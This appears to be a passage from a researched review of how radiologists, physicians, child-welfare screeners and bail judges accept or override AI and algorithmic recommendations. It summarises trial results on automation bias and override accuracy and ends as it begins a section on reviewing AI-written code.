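An earlier experiment found an even larger effect of wrong advice, but with invented AI output. As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked, with a suggested category for each. The suggestions were correct for the first ten, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The simulated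 system was right 76% of the time overall, so it also did not clearly outperform radiologists.

AI support can still improve reading on average. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), another eye-tracking study, radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI and spent more of their time on suspicious areas. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, reports that the study had 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, and that the AUC rose by 4%. The two eye-tracking studies are compatible because average performance can rise while readers do worse on the few cases where the AI is wrong.

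### Cancers that readers dismissed after the AI flagged them

Warren and colleagues studied what happens to an AI's correct warnings in arbitration. They used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres, kept the first reader's original decision, and replaced the second reader with an AI system from Google. If the centre's rules called for arbitration, a pair drawn from 22 readers made the final decision. The pairs saw the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas, but not its scores. For comparison, they also arbitrated cases using the two original human readings.

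Before arbitration, the AI matched the human readers on cancers found at screening. This comparison favours the human readers, since a cancer only counts as found at screening if the original readers found it. The AI flagged more of the interval and next-round cancers. However, it also wrongly flagged about 7% of healthy women, and combining it with a human reader produced more false alarms than combining two human readers. It was therefore better at finding cancers early, but not clearly better overall.

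Most of that advantage disappeared in arbitration. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together flagged 32% of interval cancers and 34% of next-round cancers, about twice as many as two human readers. Afterward, only 9% and 8% remained flagged, compared with 6% and 5.5% for the human pair. The arbitrating pairs dismissed the AI's correct flags for 93 women with cancer. The original readers had found 13 of these cancers at screening, while 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers.

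The pairs dismissed 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms (74%), but only about 4% of the cancers it had flagged that people had originally found at screening. The AI's sensitivity figures imply that it also flagged about 105 interval and next-round cancers, and the pairs dismissed 80 of these, or about 76%. They dismissed these cancers about as often as false alarms, so arbitration barely separated the AI's correct warnings from its wrong ones for cancers that the original readers had not found.

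By the definition used so far, all 93 dismissals were wrongful overrides, because the AI had recommended recall and the woman had cancer. But the readers may not have made a mistake on the evidence they had. Experts had marked the cancer's true location for 84 of the women, and in 36 of these cases the AI had not marked the right place. A pair of readers who examined the AI's box in one of those cases and found nothing suspicious were right about that part of the breast. The AI may have responded to something elsewhere, since its score for each box also draws on a model of the whole examination, or it may have been right by luck, and the readers had no way to tell which.

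In another 24 women, the AI had marked only the cancer, so these are the cases most likely to be real mistakes by the readers. In 20 more, it had marked the cancer and at least one wrong place. The last four women each had more than one cancer, of which the AI had found one. Even a correctly placed box may not have convinced the readers. The experts who marked the cancers' locations knew where the cancer later appeared, and the Swiss results suggest that many interval cancers leave no visible sign on the earlier mammogram. Even if the readers had recalled these women, the follow-up tests might have found nothing.

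Earlier mammograms may also have misled the readers. About three-quarters of the 93 women had one available, compared with about half of all the women in arbitration. The readers, unlike the AI, used these earlier images, and an area that has not changed in three years usually looks harmless. This extra information should help a person catch an AI's errors, but it can mislead when a cancer grows slowly.

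Compared with recalling everyone the AI flagged, arbitration spared about 25 healthy women a recall for each woman with cancer whom it dismissed. Among the women these two centres recalled after arbitration, about four were healthy for each one with cancer. Recalling the whole dismissed group would therefore have meant recalling far more healthy women for each woman with cancer than the centres normally do. Arbitration did dismiss women who had cancer, but this does not show that the readers should simply have deferred to the AI.

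Results from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of 54,991 women in real screening, suggest that readers may hold AI to a stricter standard than they hold colleagues. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that consensus discussions recalled 14.2% of women flagged by a single radiologist, but only 4.6% of those flagged by AI alone. Cancer was found in 3.4% of the women recalled from the first group and 22% of those recalled from the second. Multiplying these figures gives about one confirmed cancer for every 100 flags from AI alone and one for every 200 from a single radiologist. The panels acted on a much smaller share of the AI's flags even though these led to more confirmed cancers per flag, which looks like automation neglect.

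The 22% applies only to the AI flags that the panels found convincing enough to act on. If the panels had recalled more of the women the AI flagged, the share with cancer would probably have fallen. These figures therefore do not show that the AI was the more accurate reader, though Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* draws that conclusion in its headline.

If distrust of AI explains the dismissals, they should be less common when readers don't know that the marks came from AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers and saw the marks of a first reader, which was either a person or a commercial AI system. They were told which it was in a random half of cases. The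 AI did not outperform the human first readers. Its sensitivity was about the same, but its accuracy was 74.0%, against an average of 84.5% for the radiologists.

Each reading covered one breast. Across all 1,760 readings, with human and AI first readers combined, the results were:

| First reader's output | Number | What the second readers did |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 394 | Corrected 193 |
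| Missed cancer | 52 | Corrected 20 |
| Correct all-clear | 998 | Turned 55 into false alarms |
| Correctly flagged cancer | 316 | Dismissed 13 |

The second readers therefore corrected 48% of errors and changed 5% of correct outputs to incorrect ones, a ratio of about 9. Their review clearly helped, since the break-even ratio was about 3, but the same two rates would have made a system with 95% accuracy worse.

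All 13 dismissed cancers came from the AI's readings. The second readers knew they were looking at AI output in seven of these cases but not in the other six, which is little evidence that distrust of AI was the reason. Most of the cancers were small or subtle, and Sossavi and colleagues suggest that badly sized boxes and the distraction of many false alarms may have contributed.

Telling the second readers that the first reader was an AI made them correct its errors more often. Corrections rose from 13.6% to 19.1%, apparently as a share of all readings rather than of errors. The second readers also caught some types of error more often than others, rejecting 63% of the AI's false alarms over large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those over benign masses.

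### Alerts and all-clears in routine screening

In Germany's screening programme, the order of review is partly reversed, so the AI checks the radiologist. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 260,739 women whose mammograms at least one radiologist read with AI support, and 201,079 whose radiologists did not use it. The radiologist reads the mammogram first. If the radiologist sees nothing suspicious but the AI rates the case as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marks the area, and the radiologist can accept or reject it.

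The alert appeared 2,233 times and radiologists accepted it 1,077 times. This led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so about one in 11 of all alerts and more than a third of the recalls ended in a diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would have missed these cancers without the alert, although the other radiologist might have noticed some of them. Nobody will know how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct until two to three years of follow-up show which of those women develop cancer.

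The radiologist commits to a verdict before any alert appears, so the absence of an alert cannot weaken the first look in the way the eye-tracking study suggests. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* recommends the same order to trainees and calls it the easiest protection against anchoring on someone else's answer.

The German system labelled 154,891 examinations "normal", and radiologists could see the label before they began reading. They still recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers among them, which is a direct count of AI errors caught in real use. For each cancer found, radiologists looked at more than 7,700 examinations and recalled about 94 women who had no cancer diagnosis.

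Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations the AI labelled normal. The cancer detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than in screening without AI, compared with 17.6% higher in the actual AI group. Recalls would have been 15.0% lower instead of 2.5% lower. These figures suggest that radiologists added little by checking the examinations the AI was most confident were normal. But the label may itself have made them less careful, and the researchers could not count cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. They also did not compare the AI alone with radiologists, so the study does not show which was more accurate. Radiologists chose when to use the AI, and the researchers had to correct for this statistically.

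Leaving the cases the AI is confident about to the AI gives people more time for the uncertain ones, but they may find those hard too. Sarah Verboom, who led a Dutch study of this approach, told AuntMinnie that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was unsure about. Her team's model still cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or detection rates.

The strongest evidence on whole screening programmes comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of almost 106,000 women in Sweden. According to Lund University, the software in the AI group marked suspicious areas and sent each examination to one or two radiologists, depending on the examination's risk score. An earlier analysis, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group, and radiologists in the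 AI group did 44% less reading.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results, which cover the cancers that screening missed. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

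If radiologists had widely stopped looking once the AI found nothing, interval cancers should have increased, but they did not. Some radiologists may still have missed cancers because of the AI, while others found enough extra cancers with its help to make up for the loss. MASAI compared two ways of running a screening programme and did not test the AI alone against the radiologists, so its published rates do not show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists caught.

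## Clinical diagnosis: physicians and chatbot answers

A diagnosis has many possible answers, unlike the yes-or-no decision to recall a woman after a mammogram, so a physician can recognize that a chatbot's diagnosis is wrong without knowing the right one. The catch rate can therefore be much higher than the correction rate. Most of the research uses vignettes, written cases that give a patient's history, examination findings and test results.

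### GPT-4 in 2023

For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly assigned 50 US physicians in late 2023 to diagnose case vignettes with or without GPT-4, the OpenAI model then available through ChatGPT Plus. Both groups could use their normal references, and each physician had an hour for up to six vignettes. The vignettes were based on real patients and had never been public, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

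For each case, the physicians gave their three most likely diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing who had written it.

| Who answered | Median score per case |
|---|---|
| Physicians without GPT-4 | 74% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The adjusted difference between the two groups of physicians was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. This estimate is also imprecise (2 to 30 points) because it comes from only three runs through six cases.

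Physicians with access to GPT-4 therefore gained almost none of its advantage, probably in part because they never asked for some of the good advice it could have given. For the model-only runs, Goh and colleagues carefully developed a prompt and supplied each case in full. The physicians had to decide what to ask, and nine of the 25 in the GPT-4 group had used a language model once or never. The scoring may also have helped the model, since it rewards complete lists of findings, which a chatbot writes in seconds. The small gain therefore doesn't show that physicians read correct advice and rejected it. Goh and colleagues did not report how often that happened, or how often physicians caught GPT-4's mistakes.

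### Inserted errors in half the cases

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) at Lahore University of Management Sciences studied what physicians do when a chatbot is wrong. The protocol is *Trust or Verify?*, and the results are in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as their usual references.

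Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants in each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
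| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw correct advice. If physicians who saw correct advice chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time in every case, the other group's 76.1% average implies that its physicians chose the right diagnosis about 62% of the time when the advice was wrong. The adjusted difference gives about 54%. By either estimate, physicians seem to have reached the right diagnosis more than half the time when the advice was wrong.

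The group with error-free advice still chose the wrong diagnosis in 9.5% of cases, partly because some of its members did not consult the advice. Treating this as the rate of wrongful overrides and 62% as the correction rate gives a ratio of about 6.5. Physicians with that ratio would improve on a system less than about 87% accurate. They easily improved on the altered advice, which was right only half the time, but the error-free advice on the same six cases left no room for improvement. The estimate may be too favourable, because the frequent errors in the altered advice may have made the physicians warier than usual.

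The trial does not show how much of the drop came from automation bias. Physicians who receive wrong advice also lose the help that correct advice would have given them, even if they ignore the wrong advice completely. Measuring that loss would have required a third group without AI.

An earlier trial by the Lahore group gives some idea of how much good advice helps. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes 60 physicians who had also trained in using AI. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports their scores as 71.4% with AI and 42.6% without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. In the later trial, half the cases caused the average drop of 14 points, so scores on those cases fell by about 28 points on average. Losing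 good advice could therefore explain the whole drop. But the similarity may be a coincidence, since the physicians with AI scored much lower in the earlier trial than those with error-free advice did in the later one.

There is also evidence that wrong advice can be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, who were significantly less accurate with incorrect AI recommendations than without AI. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* mentions a randomised vignette study in which clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw systematically biased predictions.

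### Accuracy cues and traffic lights

Qazi, Ali and colleagues then tested a way to help physicians notice errors. Their June 2026 preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians each evaluated six vignettes. The physicians could again choose whether to consult the recommendations, which came from ChatGPT-5.1 and contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for three of the vignettes.

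One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard set of test questions, as a general guide to how far to trust it. The second was a rating of the recommendation for that case, averaged across three language models from different families and shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

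The benchmark figure probably explains little of this gain. It is the same for every case, so it can change only how readily a physician accepts advice in general. It also describes the unaltered model, whereas half the recommendations in the trial contained errors, so a high figure could have made physicians too trusting.

The traffic light does distinguish between cases, but it is based on the three other models' assessments, so a physician who rejects advice because the light is red may only be relaying them. The light could therefore raise the catch rate without improving the physician's judgment. The correction rate would still depend partly on what the physician knows or can look up, because a red light does not reveal the right diagnosis.

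Each physician saw either both cues or neither, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the light. The abstract also does not report separate scores for correct and incorrect advice, or a score for the three models working alone. If those models can diagnose the cases better than the physicians who see their ratings, a hospital might do better to show physicians the models' own diagnoses. A fairer test of human judgment would compare physicians who see the light with software that withholds every recommendation the models rate poorly.

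The abstract does not report what happened when the light was wrong. A green light on bad advice could make a physician less likely to check it, and a red light on good advice could lead a physician to override it wrongly. Inserted errors may also make the light look more reliable than it would be in use, because the researchers changed only ChatGPT's recommendation and the other models could still reach the right diagnosis. When a misleading case causes ChatGPT to make a natural error, the other models may well make the same one.

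The share of wrong advice matters too. Suppose the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. Suppose also that physicians accept every recommendation marked green, reject every one marked red, and find the right diagnosis themselves after half of those rejections.

| In 1,000 cases | Half the advice is wrong | One in ten recommendations is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice marked green | 100 | 20 |
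| Wrong advice marked red | 400 | 80 |
| Correct advice marked red | 50 | 90 |
| Errors corrected | 200 | 40 |
| Correct advice replaced by a wrong diagnosis | 25 | 45 |
| Change in correct diagnoses | +175 | −5 |

When only a tenth of the advice is wrong, a red light would help only if physicians treated it as a reason to look again and could recognise when the original advice was right.

### Whether the physician or the AI goes first

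Physicians who write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's have their own to compare with it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this order in *From Tool to Teammate*, using the same vignettes and scoring system as Goh and colleagues. They instructed a customised version of GPT-4 to assess each case, compare its assessment with the physician's and comment on any disagreements, then gave it to 70 US physicians.

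One group of physicians could use the AI from the start. The other group first answered alone, then pasted the case and their answers into the system, and finally kept or revised their answers. Their first answers averaged 75%, which served as the score without AI. With the AI, this group averaged 82% and the first group averaged 85%. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score with AI.

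The physicians therefore came much closer to the AI's score than those in the trial by Goh and colleagues, although the AI alone did about equally well in both trials. Pasting in the full case probably helped, because it gave the AI all the facts and the physician a complete answer. More of these physicians also had experience with such tools.

The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps. This part was worth four points per case. Among physicians who saw the AI second, scores on this part rose in 52 cases after they saw it, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83, with 102 points gained and 13 lost in total. These figures don't measure how many of the AI's errors the physicians caught.

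Having physicians answer first was meant to keep the two opinions independent, but their answers influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them, compared with 3% when it was not. This happened despite instructions to analyse the case before considering the physician's answer. An AI that repeats a physician's mistake cannot help correct it, and its agreement may make the physician more confident.

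Bentegeac and colleagues avoided this problem by preparing GPT-5's suggestions in advance. Their trial involved 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists in France, who completed 556 evaluations of complex kidney cases. Those in the AI group wrote up to three diagnoses, saw GPT-5's suggestion and could then revise their list. An answer was correct if the right diagnosis was on the list. The errors were GPT-5's own, and it was clearly more accurate than the physicians:

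| Who answered | Correct diagnosis among the top three |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 37.2% |
| AI group before seeing the suggestion | 25.4% |
| AI group after seeing the suggestion | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

Most of the lost accuracy came from correct advice that physicians did not follow. In 178 responses, the physician was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The physician switched to a correct answer in 85 of them (48%). Only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after the physician saw an incorrect suggestion.

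That second result probably makes physicians look more resistant to wrong advice than they are. The overall accuracy figures imply that the 69 were all of the initially correct answers, including those followed by a correct suggestion, which could not have misled anyone. The physicians could also list three diagnoses, so they could often add GPT-5's wrong suggestion without removing their own correct one. A physician who has to choose a single treatment may not be able to hedge this way.

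The AI group's first answers were also less accurate than those of the physicians who had no AI. This may be due to chance, or the AI group may have tried less hard because they knew a suggestion was coming. If they tried less hard, requiring physicians to make a diagnosis first would not guarantee a serious independent attempt.

### Natural errors during a consultation

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) studied naturally occurring errors by an AI assistant in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose answers came from a language model. The assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. In 140 consultations the physician could see the suggestions, and in the other 120 the assistant generated them but did not display them.

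The share of consultations in which the physician's first diagnosis matched the AI's leading suggestion was:

| AI's leading suggestion | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |
| Correct | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |

Automation bias is unlikely to explain all 29 wrong diagnoses that matched the AI's, since physicians made the same mistake in 40% of cases even when they could not see its suggestion. One reason may be that the assistant's only information came from the conversation. If the physician did not ask about an important symptom, the assistant had no information about it either.

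Showing physicians the AI's suggestions increased their agreement with it by about 17 percentage points when the suggestions were wrong and 18 when they were correct. Physicians seem to have become more likely to agree with the AI without distinguishing its good suggestions from its bad ones, much like the radiologists who used CheXpert. The physicians still benefited overall because the AI was right more often than wrong. Their top three diagnoses included the correct one in 75% of consultations with visible suggestions and 65% without.

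The evidence of harm is weak because the increase in agreement with wrong suggestions was not statistically significant. The AI was also not significantly more accurate than the physicians. One of the study's listed affiliations is Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* studied the diagnosis of rare blood diseases using records from real hospital admissions. The best models were about as accurate as physicians. The models' suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and the benefit was much smaller when the model's output was biased.

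Chatbots may be less likely to outperform physicians in real practice than on vignettes. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models, which found only 19 randomised trials among the studies that used real-world data. Models outperformed people in 33% of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic or the clinicians more experienced. Some of those models were probably weaker than current ones. But vignettes leave out much of a physician's work, because someone has already questioned the patient and chosen which findings to include. A physician who has done this work may, like the child-welfare hotline staff, know something the AI does not.

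## Risk scores: overrides by judges and child-welfare screeners

Child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect the county should investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score for most calls. Many US judges see similar scores when they decide whom to release before trial or how to sentence. According to *Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (March 2026), most tools that courts use apply traditional statistics to a few facts, such as age and criminal record. These tools are much simpler than a chatbot or a program that reads X-rays, but researchers have studied them in real decisions, with errors that nobody planted.

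### A software fault at the hotline

The county's tool uses one statistical model to estimate the chance that the county will place a child outside the home, and another to estimate the chance that someone will report a concern about the child again. The tool converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the highest score for any child in the call. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool flags the call as a mandatory investigation, but staff can decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

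Both models use county records, including earlier welfare cases, criminal justice involvement and behavioural health. After launch, a fault caused some live database queries to return zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with those the same model produced from inputs recalculated later. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. The study covered 11,802 reports and excluded those that the law required the county to investigate, because staff had no real choice about them.

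| Score on the screen | Share of reports investigated |
|---|---|
| Flagged as mandatory (all) | 66% |
| Flagged as mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| 11 to 15, but should have been higher | almost 60% |
| 11 to 15, and either correct or too high | around 30% |

Staff investigated reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15 about twice as often when those scores were too low. If they had simply followed the displayed score, the correct score would have made no difference to how often they investigated. They were worse at correcting scores that were too high. They declined to investigate 43% of the reports that the tool had wrongly flagged as mandatory, but the figures imply that they also declined up to 34% of those it had flagged correctly.

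The investigations suggest that staff were right to look into reports whose displayed scores were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case after more than half of the investigations where the score should have been higher, compared with 15% of the others. In a later regression analysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues found slight automation bias when staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation, but they found that staff overrode the scores appropriately in most cases.

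### Why the staff could correct the scores

The fault put zeros into the tool's inputs, but staff could still look up the correct information in the county's data system. A call worker who saw a low score next to a long history of earlier reports had good reason to doubt the score. Staff had also heard the call, which the tool did not use, and had learned to make these decisions from the raw records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people who start the job once the tool is in use may not do as well.

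Staff may not have realised that the scores were wrong. Someone who reads the records, forms a view and gives the score only some weight would investigate more of the families whose scores were too low, without suspecting an error. Staff did take the tool into account, since after its launch they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved the mandatory flag, up from 58%. This protection against wrong scores depends on staff continuing to read the records, and the county introduced the tool partly because the records were hard to use systematically.

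The "correct" score in this study is the one the model would have given with the right data, and that forecast can still be wrong about a particular child. If the model makes a wrong forecast from the right data, a call worker will find no missing history in the records. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether staff can catch ordinary forecasting errors. It also did not compare the staff's forecasts with the model's, so it does not show that the tool was more accurate than the people using it.

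### The selective labels problem

Judges' overrides are harder to evaluate because researchers can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. If a judge releases someone the algorithm would have detained, researchers can see whether that person misses a court date or is arrested again. They have no such outcome to check when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released.

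Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and the algorithm would also have released 80, but only 70 of them are the same people. Outcomes are known for everyone the judge released, but for only 70 of the 80 the algorithm would have released. Assuming that the other ten would have behaved like released defendants with the same scores could greatly understate their risk, because the judge may have detained them for something the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness.

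Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) estimated the missing outcomes in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They studied 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm scored defendants on factors such as age, criminal history and pending charges, and recommended detaining those with the highest risk of a new arrest. Judges rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

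Some judges are stricter than others, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, the comparison is with the 80% who have the lowest risk scores. The effect of the judge's discretion is:

judge's effect = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate among those the algorithm would have released

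Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends. A positive number means the judge released riskier people than the algorithm would have. A judge who ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm gets zero, even if the judge is stricter.

The second term in the formula includes the missing outcomes. To estimate it, Angelova and colleagues relied on the city's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift and period, so different judges saw similar defendants. If one judge releases nearly everyone below a certain score, that judge's cases show how the whole group behaves when released. Where no judge released the whole group, the researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for a range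 of score cut-offs. The method relies on extending the line correctly, but other ways of extending it gave similar results.

### Judges who did worse than the algorithm, and a few who did better

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, a simple points system, and that 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. A machine-learning model trained on the same information would have beaten 95% of the judges.

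The judges chose so poorly that releasing every defendant might not have raised the misconduct rate. Of the people they released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if they had released everyone. These figures suggest that the people they jailed were less risky than the people they released, but the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one percentage point, so the two groups may have been about equally risky.

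The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Individual judges' results are imprecise, but the differences between judges do not seem to be luck, because a judge's results in the first half of their cases helped to predict those in the second half. Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a group that very probably did worse than the algorithm and a group with a better chance of beating it. Discretion raised misconduct by an average of 3.5 points in the first group and lowered it by 1.5 points in the second.

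The stronger judges did not override the algorithm less often. Experience, sex, race, political party and having a law degree did not clearly predict which judges were stronger, although former police officers were less likely to be in the stronger group. Both groups treated the information in the score in much the same way. The difference seems to come from how they used information the score left out.

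Weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although these facts did little to predict misconduct. They were also more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or had other warning signs in their file, which did predict misconduct. They set money bail more often, while stronger judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug or alcohol problems.

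Weaker judges also overreacted to shocking cases. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for defendants unconnected to that crime fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed.

The judges had less to go on than the hotline staff. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. The report included facts that the algorithm did not use, but most of the judges apparently lacked the skill to pick out the useful ones. The later version of Angelova and colleagues' paper, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, reports the same 90% and 10%.

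### Overrides made for other reasons

A judge or call worker may agree with a prediction and still have a good reason to reject the recommendation. Some overrides counted so far as mistakes because they made the prediction worse may therefore have been justified. Suppose a family's long record gives it a hotline score of 19, but the county looked into the same complaint last month and found nothing. The forecast may be accurate, and the call worker may still be right not to send another investigator. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that staff are not supposed to follow the score in every case, because it measures only one of the things that matter.

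Researchers call this the omitted payoff problem, and it is especially serious in sentencing, where judges also consider punishment and deterrence. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes a Virginia sentencing tool that would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had always followed it. Young people are more likely to reoffend, but a judge may also think they are less to blame. Judges often departed from the tool's recommendations, which spared some young defendants longer sentences.

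This objection is weaker for the bail decisions that Angelova and colleagues studied, because the law there allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge might still care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, so the researchers also counted only violent arrests and found similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges might also favour some defendants, but when the researchers separated defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse in every group. The stronger judges also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so the weaker judges were probably not giving up accuracy for racial fairness. These checks cannot rule out every private reason, such as reluctance to jail a parent whose child has no other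 carer.

Other aims can also make decisions less fair. Pruss reports that Virginia judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than other defendants with the same risk score, and that Kentucky judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was Black. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the later analysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the staff's decisions produced smaller racial and economic disparities than the algorithm alone would have.

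Judges may also want to avoid blame. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little. In Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, recommendations for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, possibly because following a recommendation partly protects the judge from blame if the defendant commits a crime. A judge's decision to follow or reject a recommendation therefore doesn't necessarily show whether the judge trusts the algorithm's prediction.

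Pruss interviewed 15 judges in Pennsylvania about a new sentencing tool and found that they overwhelmingly ignored it. In response to years of criticism, officials had removed the risk score before the tool reached the judges, who saw only a suggestion to seek more information about people at low or high risk. Local customs and poor communication also discouraged its use. Counting every departure from such a tool as an override would exaggerate how often judges had considered its advice and disagreed.

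### How the evidence stands

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their review that risk scores have so far had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and that comparisons between judges and algorithms give mixed results. The results depend heavily on the tool and on what researchers assume about judges' aims. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in a study the review covers, estimated that a machine-learning algorithm could reduce either crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 24.7% or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges wanted. He estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic prediction mistakes, but found that whether an algorithm should replace all their decisions depends on how society weighs jail against crime.

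The first randomised trial of a risk score in court covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time, but made about as many mistakes as judges who did not see it. A further analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the score alone did worse than the judges and would have imposed cash bail unnecessarily on more people.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no evidence in these studies that judges rely too much on risk scores. Most of the research comes from the United States and covers only a few tools, and judges' habits could change as they get used to the tools. In Virginia, the recommendations influenced judges less over time, whereas the radiologists in Goldsmith-Pinkham's study rejected fewer of the AI's flags by the second year.

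## Code review: finding faults in AI-written software

Programmers usually propose changes to a shared program by submitting a pull request. In code review, another programmer reads the pull request and either approves it or asks for changes. Programmers also write automatic checks. A test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. An assertion is a statement that must be true when the program runs, such as "the returned list is in order", and the program reports an error if it is false.

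Language models now write much of the code that people review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company where the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90% by April 2026.

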